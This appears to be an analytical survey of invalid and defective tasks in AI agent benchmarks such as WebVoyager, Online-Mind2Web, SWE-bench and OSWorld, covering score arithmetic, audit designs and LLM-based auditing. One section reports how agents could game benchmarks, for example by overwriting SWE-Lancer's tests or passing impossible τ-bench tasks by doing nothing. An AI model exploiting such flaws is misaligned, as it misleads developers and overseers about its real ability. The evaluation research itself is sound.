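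Many users of Online-Mind2Web don't check for invalid tasks. *RMSWeb* dropped 55 tasks from WebVoyager but used Online-Mind2Web "without modification", perhaps because the team trusted a benchmark with active maintainers, or just because there was no ready-made list of tasks to exclude. *Back to Basics* reported 20 blocked tasks in October 2026, months after the last known entry in the log. If it used the updated tasks, these 20 are in addition to the 49 that the maintainers had already replaced.

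For these reasons, 16.3% is probably a lower bound on the share of Online-Mind2Web tasks that have had a defect at some point. It is a less reliable estimate of how many became impossible. A website that showed one user a CAPTCHA may have worked for everybody else, so the maintainers may have replaced some tasks that most evaluators could still use. They also plan to revise easy tasks once agents solve most of the benchmark, and those revisions would not be evidence of defects.

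## How invalid tasks and their removal change scores

When some of a benchmark's tasks are invalid, an agent's score combines two pass rates, one for the valid tasks and one for the rest:

observed score = v·s + (1 − v)·f

An agent's benchmark score is vs + (1 − v)f, where v is the share of valid tasks, s is the agent's success rate on them, and f is the rate at which the checker passes the agent on invalid tasks. Suppose 90% of the tasks are valid and an agent solves 70% of those. It scores 63% if it fails every invalid task, and 65% if the checker passes it on a fifth of them.

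Removing the invalid tasks leaves only s, so the score changes by:

s − observed score = (1 − v)·(s − f)

Removing invalid tasks raises an agent's score if the agent passes valid tasks more often than invalid ones. Agents usually do, but there are exceptions. In one ToolBench run, the agent automatically passed all 68 tasks judged unsolvable but passed only 33 of the other 132. Removing the unsolvable tasks would have cut its score from 50.5% to 25%.

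### WebVoyager before and after removal

Evaluators rarely report enough to work out all three quantities, but *Back to Basics* does for one agent, a small language model with separate add-ons for skills such as dragging and selecting. The agent passed 388 of the 643 WebVoyager tasks (60.3%). The team then removed 107 tasks. The agent had passed 371 of the remaining 536 (69.2%).

| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
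|---|---|---|
| Two earlier evaluations had treated the task as impossible | 48 | 595 |
| Cambridge Dictionary blocked the team's network | 43 | 552 |
| The team had run the task with outdated wording | 16 | 536 |

The agent passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so f was 15.9%. The share of tasks kept was 83.4%, and the relation gives:

83.4% × 69.2% + 16.6% × 15.9% ≈ 60.3%

The three groups of removed tasks differ in kind. The 43 dictionary tasks might still be possible from another network. A bot check blocked all but about six of the team's 86 attempts at them over two runs. If the checker passed none of the blocked attempts, removing only the dictionary tasks would have raised the score to between 63.7% and 64.7%. One website's blocking would then account for roughly 40–50% of the total increase.

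The 16 tasks with outdated wording could have been repaired. The makers of Fara-7B, another web agent, had already updated the wording of these tasks, but *Back to Basics* used the versions from 2023 and 2024. It did repair 64 hotel and flight tasks by moving their dates forward three years. Otherwise, up to 64 more tasks would have been outdated, and the gap between the two scores could have been much larger.

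The team chose which tasks to remove based on their website or wording, not on whether an agent had solved them, and used the same 536 tasks for every agent. Both precautions matter because the effect of removal was larger than some of the improvements the paper reports. Training one part of another agent raised its WebVoyager score by 5.6 points, from 59.9% to 65.5%, while removing tasks added 8.9 points without any change to the agent. A reader who compared a score on 536 tasks with someone else's score on 643 could easily mistake the removal for progress, and *Back to Basics* warns against this comparison.

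Invalid tasks also make the differences between agents look smaller. On the 536 tasks, the paper's main agent scored 65.5% and the untrained model on its own 45.5%, a difference of 20 points. If both had passed 15.9% of the removed tasks, they would have scored 57.2% and 40.6% on the full set, a difference of 16.7 points. The ranking stays the same if both agents pass invalid tasks equally often.

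### What the 17 accepted attempts mean

The agent should not have been able to pass an impossible or blocked task, so either some of the 107 tasks were possible after all, or the checker accepted failed attempts.

At least 11 of the 17 passes were probably on tasks outside Cambridge Dictionary, since so few attempts on that site avoided the bot check. Those passes cover 11 or more of the 64 tasks removed as impossible or outdated. Some of these tasks may well have been possible, since evaluators have mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones before, and an agent can sometimes finish a task despite outdated wording.

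The checker is another plausible cause. A language model, GPT-4o, judged each attempt from the agent's answer and the last 15 screenshots. According to Akkil and colleagues, automated checkers for WebVoyager disagree with human graders in 20–40% of cases. An agent that can't find the requested item may report a similar one, and a checker may accept that answer if the page looks plausible and the answer sounds confident.

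The two explanations give almost the same success rate on valid tasks, s. If all 17 passes were mistakes by the checker, s is 69.2%. If all 17 were real, the team wrongly removed at least those 17 valid tasks, and the 107 removed tasks probably included other valid ones that the agent failed. At the agent's usual success rate, 17 successes would imply about 24 or 25 valid tasks, and s would still be about 69%.

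But the explanations differ in what they imply about the checker. A checker that passes 16% of attempts at impossible tasks might also pass 16% of failed attempts at valid tasks. In that case, the agent's real success rate on the 536 tasks would be lower than the reported one. If p is the real rate and the checker never rejects a correct attempt:

p + (1 − p) × 15.9% = 69.2%

This gives p ≈ 63.4%, almost six points below the reported score. Removing invalid tasks does not correct this error. A person could find out which explanation is right by watching the 17 attempts, which would take much less work than auditing 643 tasks.

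### Why the Online-Mind2Web score barely changed

On Online-Mind2Web, removing the 20 blocked tasks raised the same agent's score by only 0.4 points, from 25.7% to 26.1%, for two reasons.

The team removed 6.7% of the benchmark, compared with 16.6% of WebVoyager. It removed only blocked tasks, so any outdated tasks on accessible websites stayed in.

The agent also passed the removed tasks almost as often as the others, at 20% (four of 20) compared with 26.1%. If it had failed all 20, its score on the full set would have been 24.3%, and removing them would have raised it by 1.7 points.

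Even then, the effect would have been modest because the agent was weak. An agent that fails three quarters of the valid tasks gains little when evaluators remove tasks it can't pass, since it would probably have failed most of them even if they had been valid. A small change in score after removal is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark has few invalid tasks.

### Why the same defects matter more as agents improve

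The share of an agent's failures that invalid tasks cause is:

(1 − v)(1 − f) / [v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

The ratio is the number of failures on invalid tasks divided by the number of all failures. Suppose that 5% of tasks are invalid and the checker fails every attempt at them.

| Success on valid tasks | Observed score | Share of failures caused by invalid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 7% |
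| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

The number of invalid tasks is the same in every row, but agents fail fewer valid tasks as they improve. A developer who studies the 30% agent's failures will mostly find mistakes worth fixing, while one who studies the 95% agent's failures will spend about half of that work on tasks the agent could not solve however much it improved.

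Progress near the top of the scale also looks slower than it is. An agent that improves from 95% to 97.5% on valid tasks halves its failure rate on those tasks. If 5% of all tasks are invalid and the agent fails all of them, its overall failure rate falls only from 9.75% to 7.4%, or by about a quarter.

No agent can score above v + (1 − v)·f, which is 95% in this example. A higher score means that fewer tasks are invalid than the auditor thought, or that the checker passes some of them. High scores are therefore a rough check on an audit. If an agent fails a share x of all tasks, the share of invalid tasks can't exceed x / (1 − f).

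### The best current scores

The leading agents now score high enough for invalid tasks to matter. Steel, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, keeps a ranking of published WebVoyager results. As of October 2026, browser-control, a program that lets Claude Fable 5 operate a browser, led with 99.19%. Alumnium followed with 98.5% and Surfer 2 with 97.1%.

The top-scoring agent passed 610 of 615 tasks, so 28 of the original 643 are missing. Steel's note mentions four tasks excluded as currently impossible but does not explain the other 24. On all 643, the agent would score 94.9% if it failed every missing task and 99.2% if it passed them all.

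This result also casts doubt on the list of 48 impossible tasks that *Back to Basics* used. The browser-control run passed 610 tasks, and at most 33 others failed or were missing from the run, so at least 15 of the 48 must be among the passes. Those tasks may have been possible from the start or become possible later, the developers may have reworded them, or the checker may have been wrong. Rewording is a realistic possibility because a run of the same program with Claude Opus 4.8 used 47 edited instructions.

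In December 2026 the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of open web agents (Wiggers, 2026). The largest has a reported score of 94.2% on WebVoyager, just below the 95.4% of a competing model, GLM-5.3-Flash (Le Fil IA, 2026). The first MolmoWeb was tested on the set of 595 tasks. If MolmoWeb 2 was too, the largest model's score on all 643 could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%.

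Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking, last updated in April 2026, puts Browser Use's commercial agent first with 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 second with 93%. Müller, who runs Browser Use, stresses in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that the company kept all 300 tasks. He attributes the agent's few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed.

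If Müller is right, the agent solves almost every valid task, and Online-Mind2Web can no longer measure its improvement. A score of 97% leaves only nine failures, so if the 20 tasks that *Back to Basics* removed were impossible for everyone, the checker must have wrongly passed at least 11 of them. More likely, many of those websites did not block Browser Use's browser, which the company has designed to be hard to detect. But the 97% could still include some false passes, because Browser Use built the checker, and Müller reports that the company aligned it with human graders without giving an agreement rate.

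Steel lists a score of 90.53% for ABP, an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.6, while Müller lists 86%. Excluded tasks may explain the difference, though neither source mentions any. Passing 258 tasks would give the agent 86% on all 300 tasks and 90.53% on 285, so the higher figure probably leaves out 15 tasks.

Differences in set-up can change scores much more than excluding invalid tasks does. According to Le Fil IA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% on Online-Mind2Web when GPT-6 Luna was the checker, about 20 points below ABP's result with the same model on all 300 tasks. The difference could come from the checker, changes to the websites, or the program that connects the model to the browser. Steel lists an agent, Navigator, that scored 78.7% with human graders but 64.7% with WebJudge, the benchmark's standard automated checker.

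Princeton University's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard has the lowest set of results, with a best score of 42.33%. The agent with that score used GPT-5, which scored 32% in another set-up. Princeton has stopped adding new models, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of current ability.

### How evaluators of WebVoyager chose their tasks

Evaluators began removing tasks when agents were much weaker. The table below covers the 11 evaluations that Akkil and colleagues compared. Its last column, calculated from their figures, gives the range of possible scores on all 643 tasks, from the score if the agent had failed every removed task to the score if it had passed them all.

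| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported score | Possible score on all 643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (with images) | 0 | 57% | 57% |
| Wilbur | 0 | 53% | 53% |
| Agent-E | 0 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with automatic validation | 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 81.6–82.1% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.8–86.0% |
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.5–90.0% |
| Runner H | Unstated | 67% | Unknown |
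| Project Mariner | Unstated | 83.5% | Unknown |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Unstated | 90.5% | Unknown |
| Operator | Unstated | 87% | Unknown |

Browser Use reported 89% on 588 tasks, or about 524 passes. Convergence reported 82% on 640 tasks, or about 525 passes. The two agents passed almost the same number of tasks, despite the seven-point gap in their scores. Skyvern passed about 545, more than Browser Use, although its reported score was lower.

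Browser Use passed 21 fewer tasks than Skyvern, which passed 545. This doesn't show that Browser Use was the weaker agent, because nobody knows how it would have done on the 55 tasks it left out. If all 55 were impossible, leaving them out was reasonable, and the other agents' scores were too low.

But if many of the 55 tasks were difficult but possible, as Akkil and colleagues judged, removing them made the benchmark easier, and the score no longer measures success on all valid tasks. Suppose 25 of the 55 were possible and the agent would have solved ten of them. Its score on all valid tasks would then be 534 out of 613, or 87.1%, two percentage points below the reported score.

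Rewriting tasks can raise scores without affecting the number removed. Skyvern deleted only eight tasks, but Akkil and colleagues report that it made numerous others easier, including the search for a five-star cookie recipe, though they don't give a total. If Skyvern had made 40 tasks easier and its success rate on them had risen from 50% to 90%, it would have gained 16 passes, or 2.5 percentage points overall. That is more than the width of its range in the table, so scores may not be comparable even when few tasks are removed.

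Scores also differed because of how evaluators checked the results. Browser Use's automated checker labelled each attempt a success, a failure or unknown, and people then reviewed only the failures and unknowns. This corrects attempts the checker wrongly failed but not those it wrongly passed. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and a checker mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the score is 74% before review and 82% after people review only the failures.

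Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing a task once it becomes impossible and recalculating all earlier scores without it. That requires results for individual tasks, which many developers don't publish. OSU NLP publishes them for Online-Mind2Web so that anyone who tests an agent on part of the benchmark can compare it with earlier agents on the same tasks. The published results include the human graders' verdicts. They would also let the maintainers drop an invalid task and update old scores without running the agents again.

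### Operator's two scores

OpenAI reported that Operator succeeded on 87% of WebVoyager tasks, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version of the benchmark. The lower figure has a sampling error of about four points either way, which is too small to explain the 18.4-point gap. But the two evaluations differed in several ways, and some of the changes should have raised the score.

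| Change in the revised evaluation | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Easy tasks removed | Lower |
| Harder tasks added | Lower |
| Answers from another website count as failures | Lower |
| Dates updated and wording clarified | Higher, unless OpenAI had already repaired or removed these tasks |
| Human help with CAPTCHAs and retries after outages allowed | Higher, unless OpenAI did the same |
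| Human graders follow written criteria for each task | Unclear, because OpenAI's grading method is unknown |

The first two changes probably account for only part of the gap. Akkil and colleagues considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy, because an agent could answer them from memory or with a simple search. An example is the world record for the men's 100 metres. Suppose that Operator had solved all of these. Its success rate on the other 85% would have been:

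(87% − 15%) / 85% ≈ 84.7%

Removing the easy tasks would therefore have lowered Operator's score by only about 2.3 points. About 10% of the revised benchmark consists of more demanding tasks, such as finding Adobe's earnings target in a press release. If all of these were new and Operator failed every one, its score would fall further to about 76.2%. Even under this deliberately extreme assumption, the other changes would have to account for the remaining 7.6 points.

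The ban on answers from other websites could explain some of the remainder. Stricter grading could also explain some of it, since a grader with written criteria may reject an answer that merely looks plausible.

Operator and the websites may also have changed between the tests. Steel distinguishes the original Operator of January 2025 from a later version based on OpenAI's o3 model, and Akkil and colleagues don't specify which they used. The later version would presumably have done better, which would make the drop harder to explain. The share of tasks from each website changed too, because the revised benchmark has 35 tasks for each site and 45 for search engines.

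Akkil and colleagues present the lower score as a sign that their evaluation is more rigorous. Their rules are certainly clearer, but the gap does not measure how much invalid tasks or lax grading had inflated the 87%. Measuring that would require running one version of Operator on both task sets in the same week, with the same graders and retry rules. Grading each attempt under both the old and the new rule about websites would then show by how many points the new rule lowers the score.

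## Comparing audit rates across benchmarks

The same benchmark can have very different audit rates depending on how auditors choose which tasks to examine. They can check a random sample, review every task, look only at tasks that agents failed, or wait for users to complain.

### What each design can estimate

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ten are impossible, and ten have such lenient checkers that an agent always passes them. The other 80 are sound, and the agent solves 56 of them. It therefore fails 34 tasks, ten of which are impossible.

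A random sample of tasks can be used to estimate the share of defective tasks in the whole benchmark. If the true share is 20%, an estimate from 50 tasks would usually be within about eight percentage points of it.

A full review has no sampling error, though reviewers can still misjudge tasks. When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, one author examined all 361 tasks in the usual version and another gave a second opinion on a random selection. Screening every task automatically and having people review only the flagged ones takes less reviewing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) did this for the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. The screening flagged 286 tasks, so the count of defective tasks leaves out any that the screening missed among the other 445.

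An audit of the agent's 34 failed tasks would find that ten, or 29%, are impossible. It would show only that at least 10% of the whole benchmark is defective, because the agent passes every task with a lenient checker and the audit would miss those. The 29% would be higher for a better agent, which would fail fewer of the sound tasks.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) used this design for a benchmark on building data pipelines. It examined the failures of only one agent and acknowledges that other agents might have revealed more defects. Testing several would have been too expensive, since each run takes days and costs hundreds of dollars.

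Selecting hard tasks has a similar effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most a third of trials. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Even if that rate held for all 1,311, the broken tasks among them would be only 6.6% of the original pool.

A log of complaints, such as the one for Online-Mind2Web, also gives only a floor, because users don't check every task.

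### The 2026 re-audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between about August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any defect they reported.

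The auditors found serious defects in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Defect | Problems | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

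In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a solution that gives the function another name fails with an import error. Another problem comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three reported faults. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the others.

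The audit shows that at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is defective; the 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The 362 unaudited problems are probably sounder, because o3 solved them consistently, but they may still contain defects.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the description. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1.

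The other 362 problems may also have tests that accept wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's problems without a correct fix. If none of those problems were among the 82, the total would be 21.6%.

If all 82 problems were impossible, a model could score above 83.6% only by remembering solutions. The 31 unexpected successes suggest that models can do this, in which case a higher score would be a poor sign of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

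### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5–10% of the problems were invalid. They also started from failures, inspecting 40 of the 85 problems (out of 500) that none of the five leading entries on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid, or 35%.

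Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Also assuming the same rate among problems that only one or two of the five entries had solved gave an upper estimate of 10%.

The upper estimate of 10% is 50 problems, which is 35% of about 143 hard problems. That is close to the 138 that OpenAI examined, so the two audits differ mainly in the share of hard problems found defective, which was 59.4% in OpenAI's audit and 35% in the other.

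Chance could explain part of this difference. With 14 invalid problems in a sample of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%. At the upper end, about 14% of the problems in the whole benchmark would be invalid, which is still below OpenAI's lower bound.

OpenAI's larger team is a more plausible explanation for the difference in rates than a more lenient standard in Brand and Denain's audit. OpenAI had at least six engineers per problem, any of whom could raise a defect, so its audit was less likely to overlook one. Brand and Denain's standard is unlikely to have been more lenient, because they deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid. In one such case, the description mentioned negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes.

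Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still cites this estimate. It also leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems. Agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once elsewhere, so most are unusable only in Epoch AI's set-up.

### How defects survived three reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI removed every problem in which at least one of three developers found a major defect. About 32% of the problems remained, and many of those were still defective.

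Suppose that half of the original problems were defective and that the developers' mistakes were independent. If 16.4% of the survivors are defective, the share of defective problems that all three developers missed is:

(16.4% × 31.7%) / 50% ≈ 10.4%

Each developer would then have missed about 47% of the defective problems, since 0.47³ ≈ 0.104. The result changes little if 40% or 60% of the original problems were defective.

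However, the developers' mistakes were probably not independent. They followed the same instructions and looked at the original fix before rating the description, so they may have overlooked the same gaps. If all three always missed the same defects, each would have had to miss only 10.4% of them. In that case, adding more reviewers with the same instructions wouldn't have helped much.

The standard may also have changed. The 2024 screening kept problems whose tests might reject unusual but correct solutions, and the 2026 audit could have counted some of these problems as defective. The developers in 2024 also had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject, while by 2026 OpenAI had 64 real attempts at each problem.

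### Failed attempts by computer-use agents

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited individual attempts instead of tasks. They took 150 public recordings of attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, with a quota for each benchmark. Two language models judged every recording. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the recordings, including every one on which the models disagreed.

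| Benchmark | Failed attempts | Agent really failed | Checker rejected a correct result | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Broken tasks caused seven of the failures (4.7%, 95% confidence interval 2.3% to 9.3%). In one OSWorld task, the agent had to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Checkers wrongly rejected another 16 attempts (10.7%). In WebArena, for example, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing.

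In the other 122 cases, the agent was at fault. Most often, in 48 cases, it stopped too early, did not check its work properly or failed to notice that an action had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Another 43 failures came from poor planning and 17 from errors in carrying out a plan, such as clicking the wrong button. The remaining 14 did not fit these groups or were unclear.

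The 4.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% count different things. OpenAI included problems whose tests were unfair, while Dong and colleagues counted broken tasks separately from correct attempts that the checker rejected. Their combined rate of 15.3% is therefore the closer equivalent. OpenAI also examined only problems that a strong model had trouble with. Defects account for a smaller share of a weaker agent's failures because it also fails many sound tasks.

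Even the 15.3% is uncertain. For the 104 recordings that people reviewed, estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% (one language model) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). The results for single benchmarks are even less certain. Finding no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

### Defects that were there from the start

Defects that an audit finds in an old benchmark are not necessarily due to its age. Two comparisons show how many defects a benchmark can have that age did not cause.

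WebArena is self-hosted, so a task about a shop's orders from January to May 2023 will not go out of date. *WebArena Verified* (2025) audited all 812 tasks and still had to clarify ambiguous instructions and repair checkers that did not match their tasks. On the agent tested, the repairs reduced false negatives (correct attempts scored as failures) by about 11%.

These defects can't have come from changes to the websites, so they were almost certainly there when the benchmark was released. Some also let agents pass when they should have failed. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes tasks that required an agent to retrieve information, but the original checker only tested whether it had reached the right page. The revised checker also requires the agent to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated.

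The recordings Dong and colleagues examined fit this pattern. They include 23 failed attempts from each of WebArena and AssistantBench. In WebArena, the checker rejected five correct results, and no task was broken. AssistantBench, which runs on the live web, had five broken tasks and no wrongly rejected results. The numbers are small, but a difference of five to zero in broken tasks would arise by chance about one time in 20.

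The other comparison uses new tasks, which had no time to become outdated. For *ASSISTANTBENCH*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people for time-consuming web searches they had recently needed to do. They rejected 56 of the 128 tasks they received (44%) for not meeting the benchmark's criteria. A task had to be realistic, take a person at least several minutes, and have an answer that a program could check and that was unlikely to change soon.

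One rejected task was to find the cheapest ticket for *The Lion King* in New York that night. Another, which has many possible answers, was to find places in Barcelona that have Gaudí statues and are free to visit. Both are reasonable requests, but they don't suit a benchmark with stored answers. Other tasks needed only small changes. For example, a request for the "nearest" outlet with certain shops became a request for outlets in Ontario.

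The 44% is close to the 47% from the 2025 audit of Mind2Web, but the similarity means little because the audits used very different criteria. The 44% does show that many tasks can be rejected even before any have aged. Some of the Mind2Web tasks that failed the 2025 audit, such as bookings for a fixed date, would probably have failed a filter like AssistantBench's in 2023.

Such a filter only delays ageing. Of AssistantBench's 214 tasks, 43.5% specify a date that keeps the answer fixed, and 15.4% have answers that are very unlikely to change for several years. The other 41.1%, such as questions about a business, have answers that were expected to stay the same for only about a year. The filter also can't keep websites accessible. Dong and colleagues attribute the broken AssistantBench tasks to search engines that no longer worked or required CAPTCHAs, not to outdated answers.

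### Defects that raise scores

Audits that examine only failed runs miss defects that let agents pass wrongly. Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to look for both these defects and those that make agents fail wrongly in ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

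These are counts of benchmarks, so "seven of ten" doesn't mean that 70% of tasks were defective. A benchmark could fail because of one serious flaw. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much some of the flaws could change a score:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Possible error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 too high |
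| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that outputs the whole database also passes some other tasks | 40 too high |
| WebArena | The checker ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4–5.2 too high |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100 too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 too high |
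| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Website changes broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 too low |

The errors for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are the amounts an agent could gain by exploiting each benchmark's flaw, so published scores weren't necessarily wrong by that much. SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password. An agent that didn't do this would gain nothing from the flaw. The KernelBench figure is better evidence of an inflated result because it comes from a re-examination of code that an AI system had actually produced.

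The OSWorld error is probably close to the maximum. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28%) are broken, so an agent could lose 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

SWE-bench Verified met every condition for task validity on Zhu and colleagues' checklist. Each problem was considered solvable because the project's developers had solved it. OpenAI's later audit shows that this isn't enough, because the developers' fix proves that some solution passes the tests, but not that an agent could find one from the description. The checklist is useful for finding flaws in how a benchmark works, but finding defects in individual tasks requires examining the tasks.

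### Different rates for the same benchmark

The table below shows how much the audits differ in what they examined and what they counted.

| Audit | Design | Examined | Counted as a defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Mind2Web | Random sample | 650 tasks | Invalid task or outdated reference path | 47% |
| Epoch AI, OSWorld | Full review | 361 tasks | Serious error that makes a task invalid | About 10% |
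| *WebArena Verified* | Full review | 812 tasks | Ambiguous instruction or mismatched checker | About 11% fewer false negatives after repair |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Full screening, then review of flagged tasks | 731 tasks, 286 of them in depth | Unfair or lenient tests, incomplete or misleading instructions | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Failures only | 138 of 500 problems | Flaw that makes a problem extremely difficult or impossible | 59.4% of those examined, at least 16.4% of all |
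| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | Failures only | 40 of 85 unsolved problems | Unclear description or overly strict tests | 35% of those examined |
| Dong and colleagues, five benchmarks | Failures only | 150 failed attempts | Broken task, or correct result rejected | 4.7% and 10.7% of those examined |
| Online-Mind2Web's maintainers | Log of complaints | 300 tasks | Problem that led to a replacement | At least 16.3% |
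| Yoran and colleagues, AssistantBench | Screening of new tasks | 128 proposals | Failure to meet the benchmark's criteria | 44% |

The audit rate for SWE-bench Pro depends on how a defect is defined. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. By July, the company had retracted this recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers found defects in 249 tasks (34.1%), while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found them in 200 (27.4%).

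A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* who independently audited the whole benchmark reported that only 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. But OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. Lenient tests were the main defect in 9.4% of tasks according to the human reviewers and 4.1% according to the agents. Excluding those tasks lowers OpenAI's rates to 24.7% and 23.3%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

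*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, in which lenient tests were among the most common defects. A random sample includes problems that agents pass, where lenient tests can accept wrong solutions. OpenAI's screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may have made lenient tests harder to notice.

The rates for OSWorld are also shares of different things. Zhu and colleagues found 28% of the Chrome tasks broken, but those 13 tasks were only 3.5% of the benchmark's 369, and Zhu and colleagues found them before the large repair of July 2025. Dong and colleagues found 17.5% of the failure verdicts wrong, and this share is usually higher than the share of defective tasks. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of all tasks.

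Epoch AI's 10% also depends on who reviewed the tasks. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides. One author considered this hopelessly ambiguous, because it could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The other thought it clearly meant the text. The two found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides or code were less likely to consider a task ambiguous. Their percentages generally count only cases where both agreed, so a different pair of reviewers could have reached a different rate.

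Defect rates differ between benchmarks even when the same auditor applies the same rules. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated system to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major defects in 13.2% of mathematics tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. Mathematics tasks usually have a numerical answer and need no environment, so they have fewer parts that can be defective.

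## Using language models to find broken tasks

Reviewing tasks by hand is slow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks from SWE-bench Pro, about two hours per task. A language model can read a task's files for less than a dollar, so maintainers can afford to check a whole benchmark. But the model will miss some defects and flag some sound tasks. Recall is the share of real defects it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

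### How BenchGuard audits a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system for benchmarks whose tasks have a defined output and a way to check it. For each task, BenchGuard reads the instruction, the reference solution (a program that produces the expected result), the checker's code and the description of the environment.

BenchGuard looks for contradictions between these files, which are easy to miss when reviewing each file separately. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, tells the agent to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the checker looks for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

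BenchGuard gives a language model all four kinds of file in a single prompt and has it work through six steps:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Compare the reference solution with the instruction, line by line.
3. Check whether the checker tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for gaps in the instruction. Details that an agent can look up, such as column names, don't count. Choices it would have to guess, such as a statistical threshold, do.
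5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems in the environment.
6. Merge findings that one fix would resolve, and split those that need separate fixes.

BenchGuard gives each finding a defect type, a severity, a description, the lines of code that support it, a suggested fix and a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence is the model's own estimate, and Tu and colleagues warn that it isn't calibrated, so a finding with a confidence of 0.9 may be wrong more than one time in ten.

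BenchGuard can also read a program that an agent wrote for the task. It prompts the model to treat this program as one possible interpretation of the task, which may be wrong. A program that differs from the reference solution can reveal hidden assumptions, for example when the checker rejects correct results because they are in a different order.

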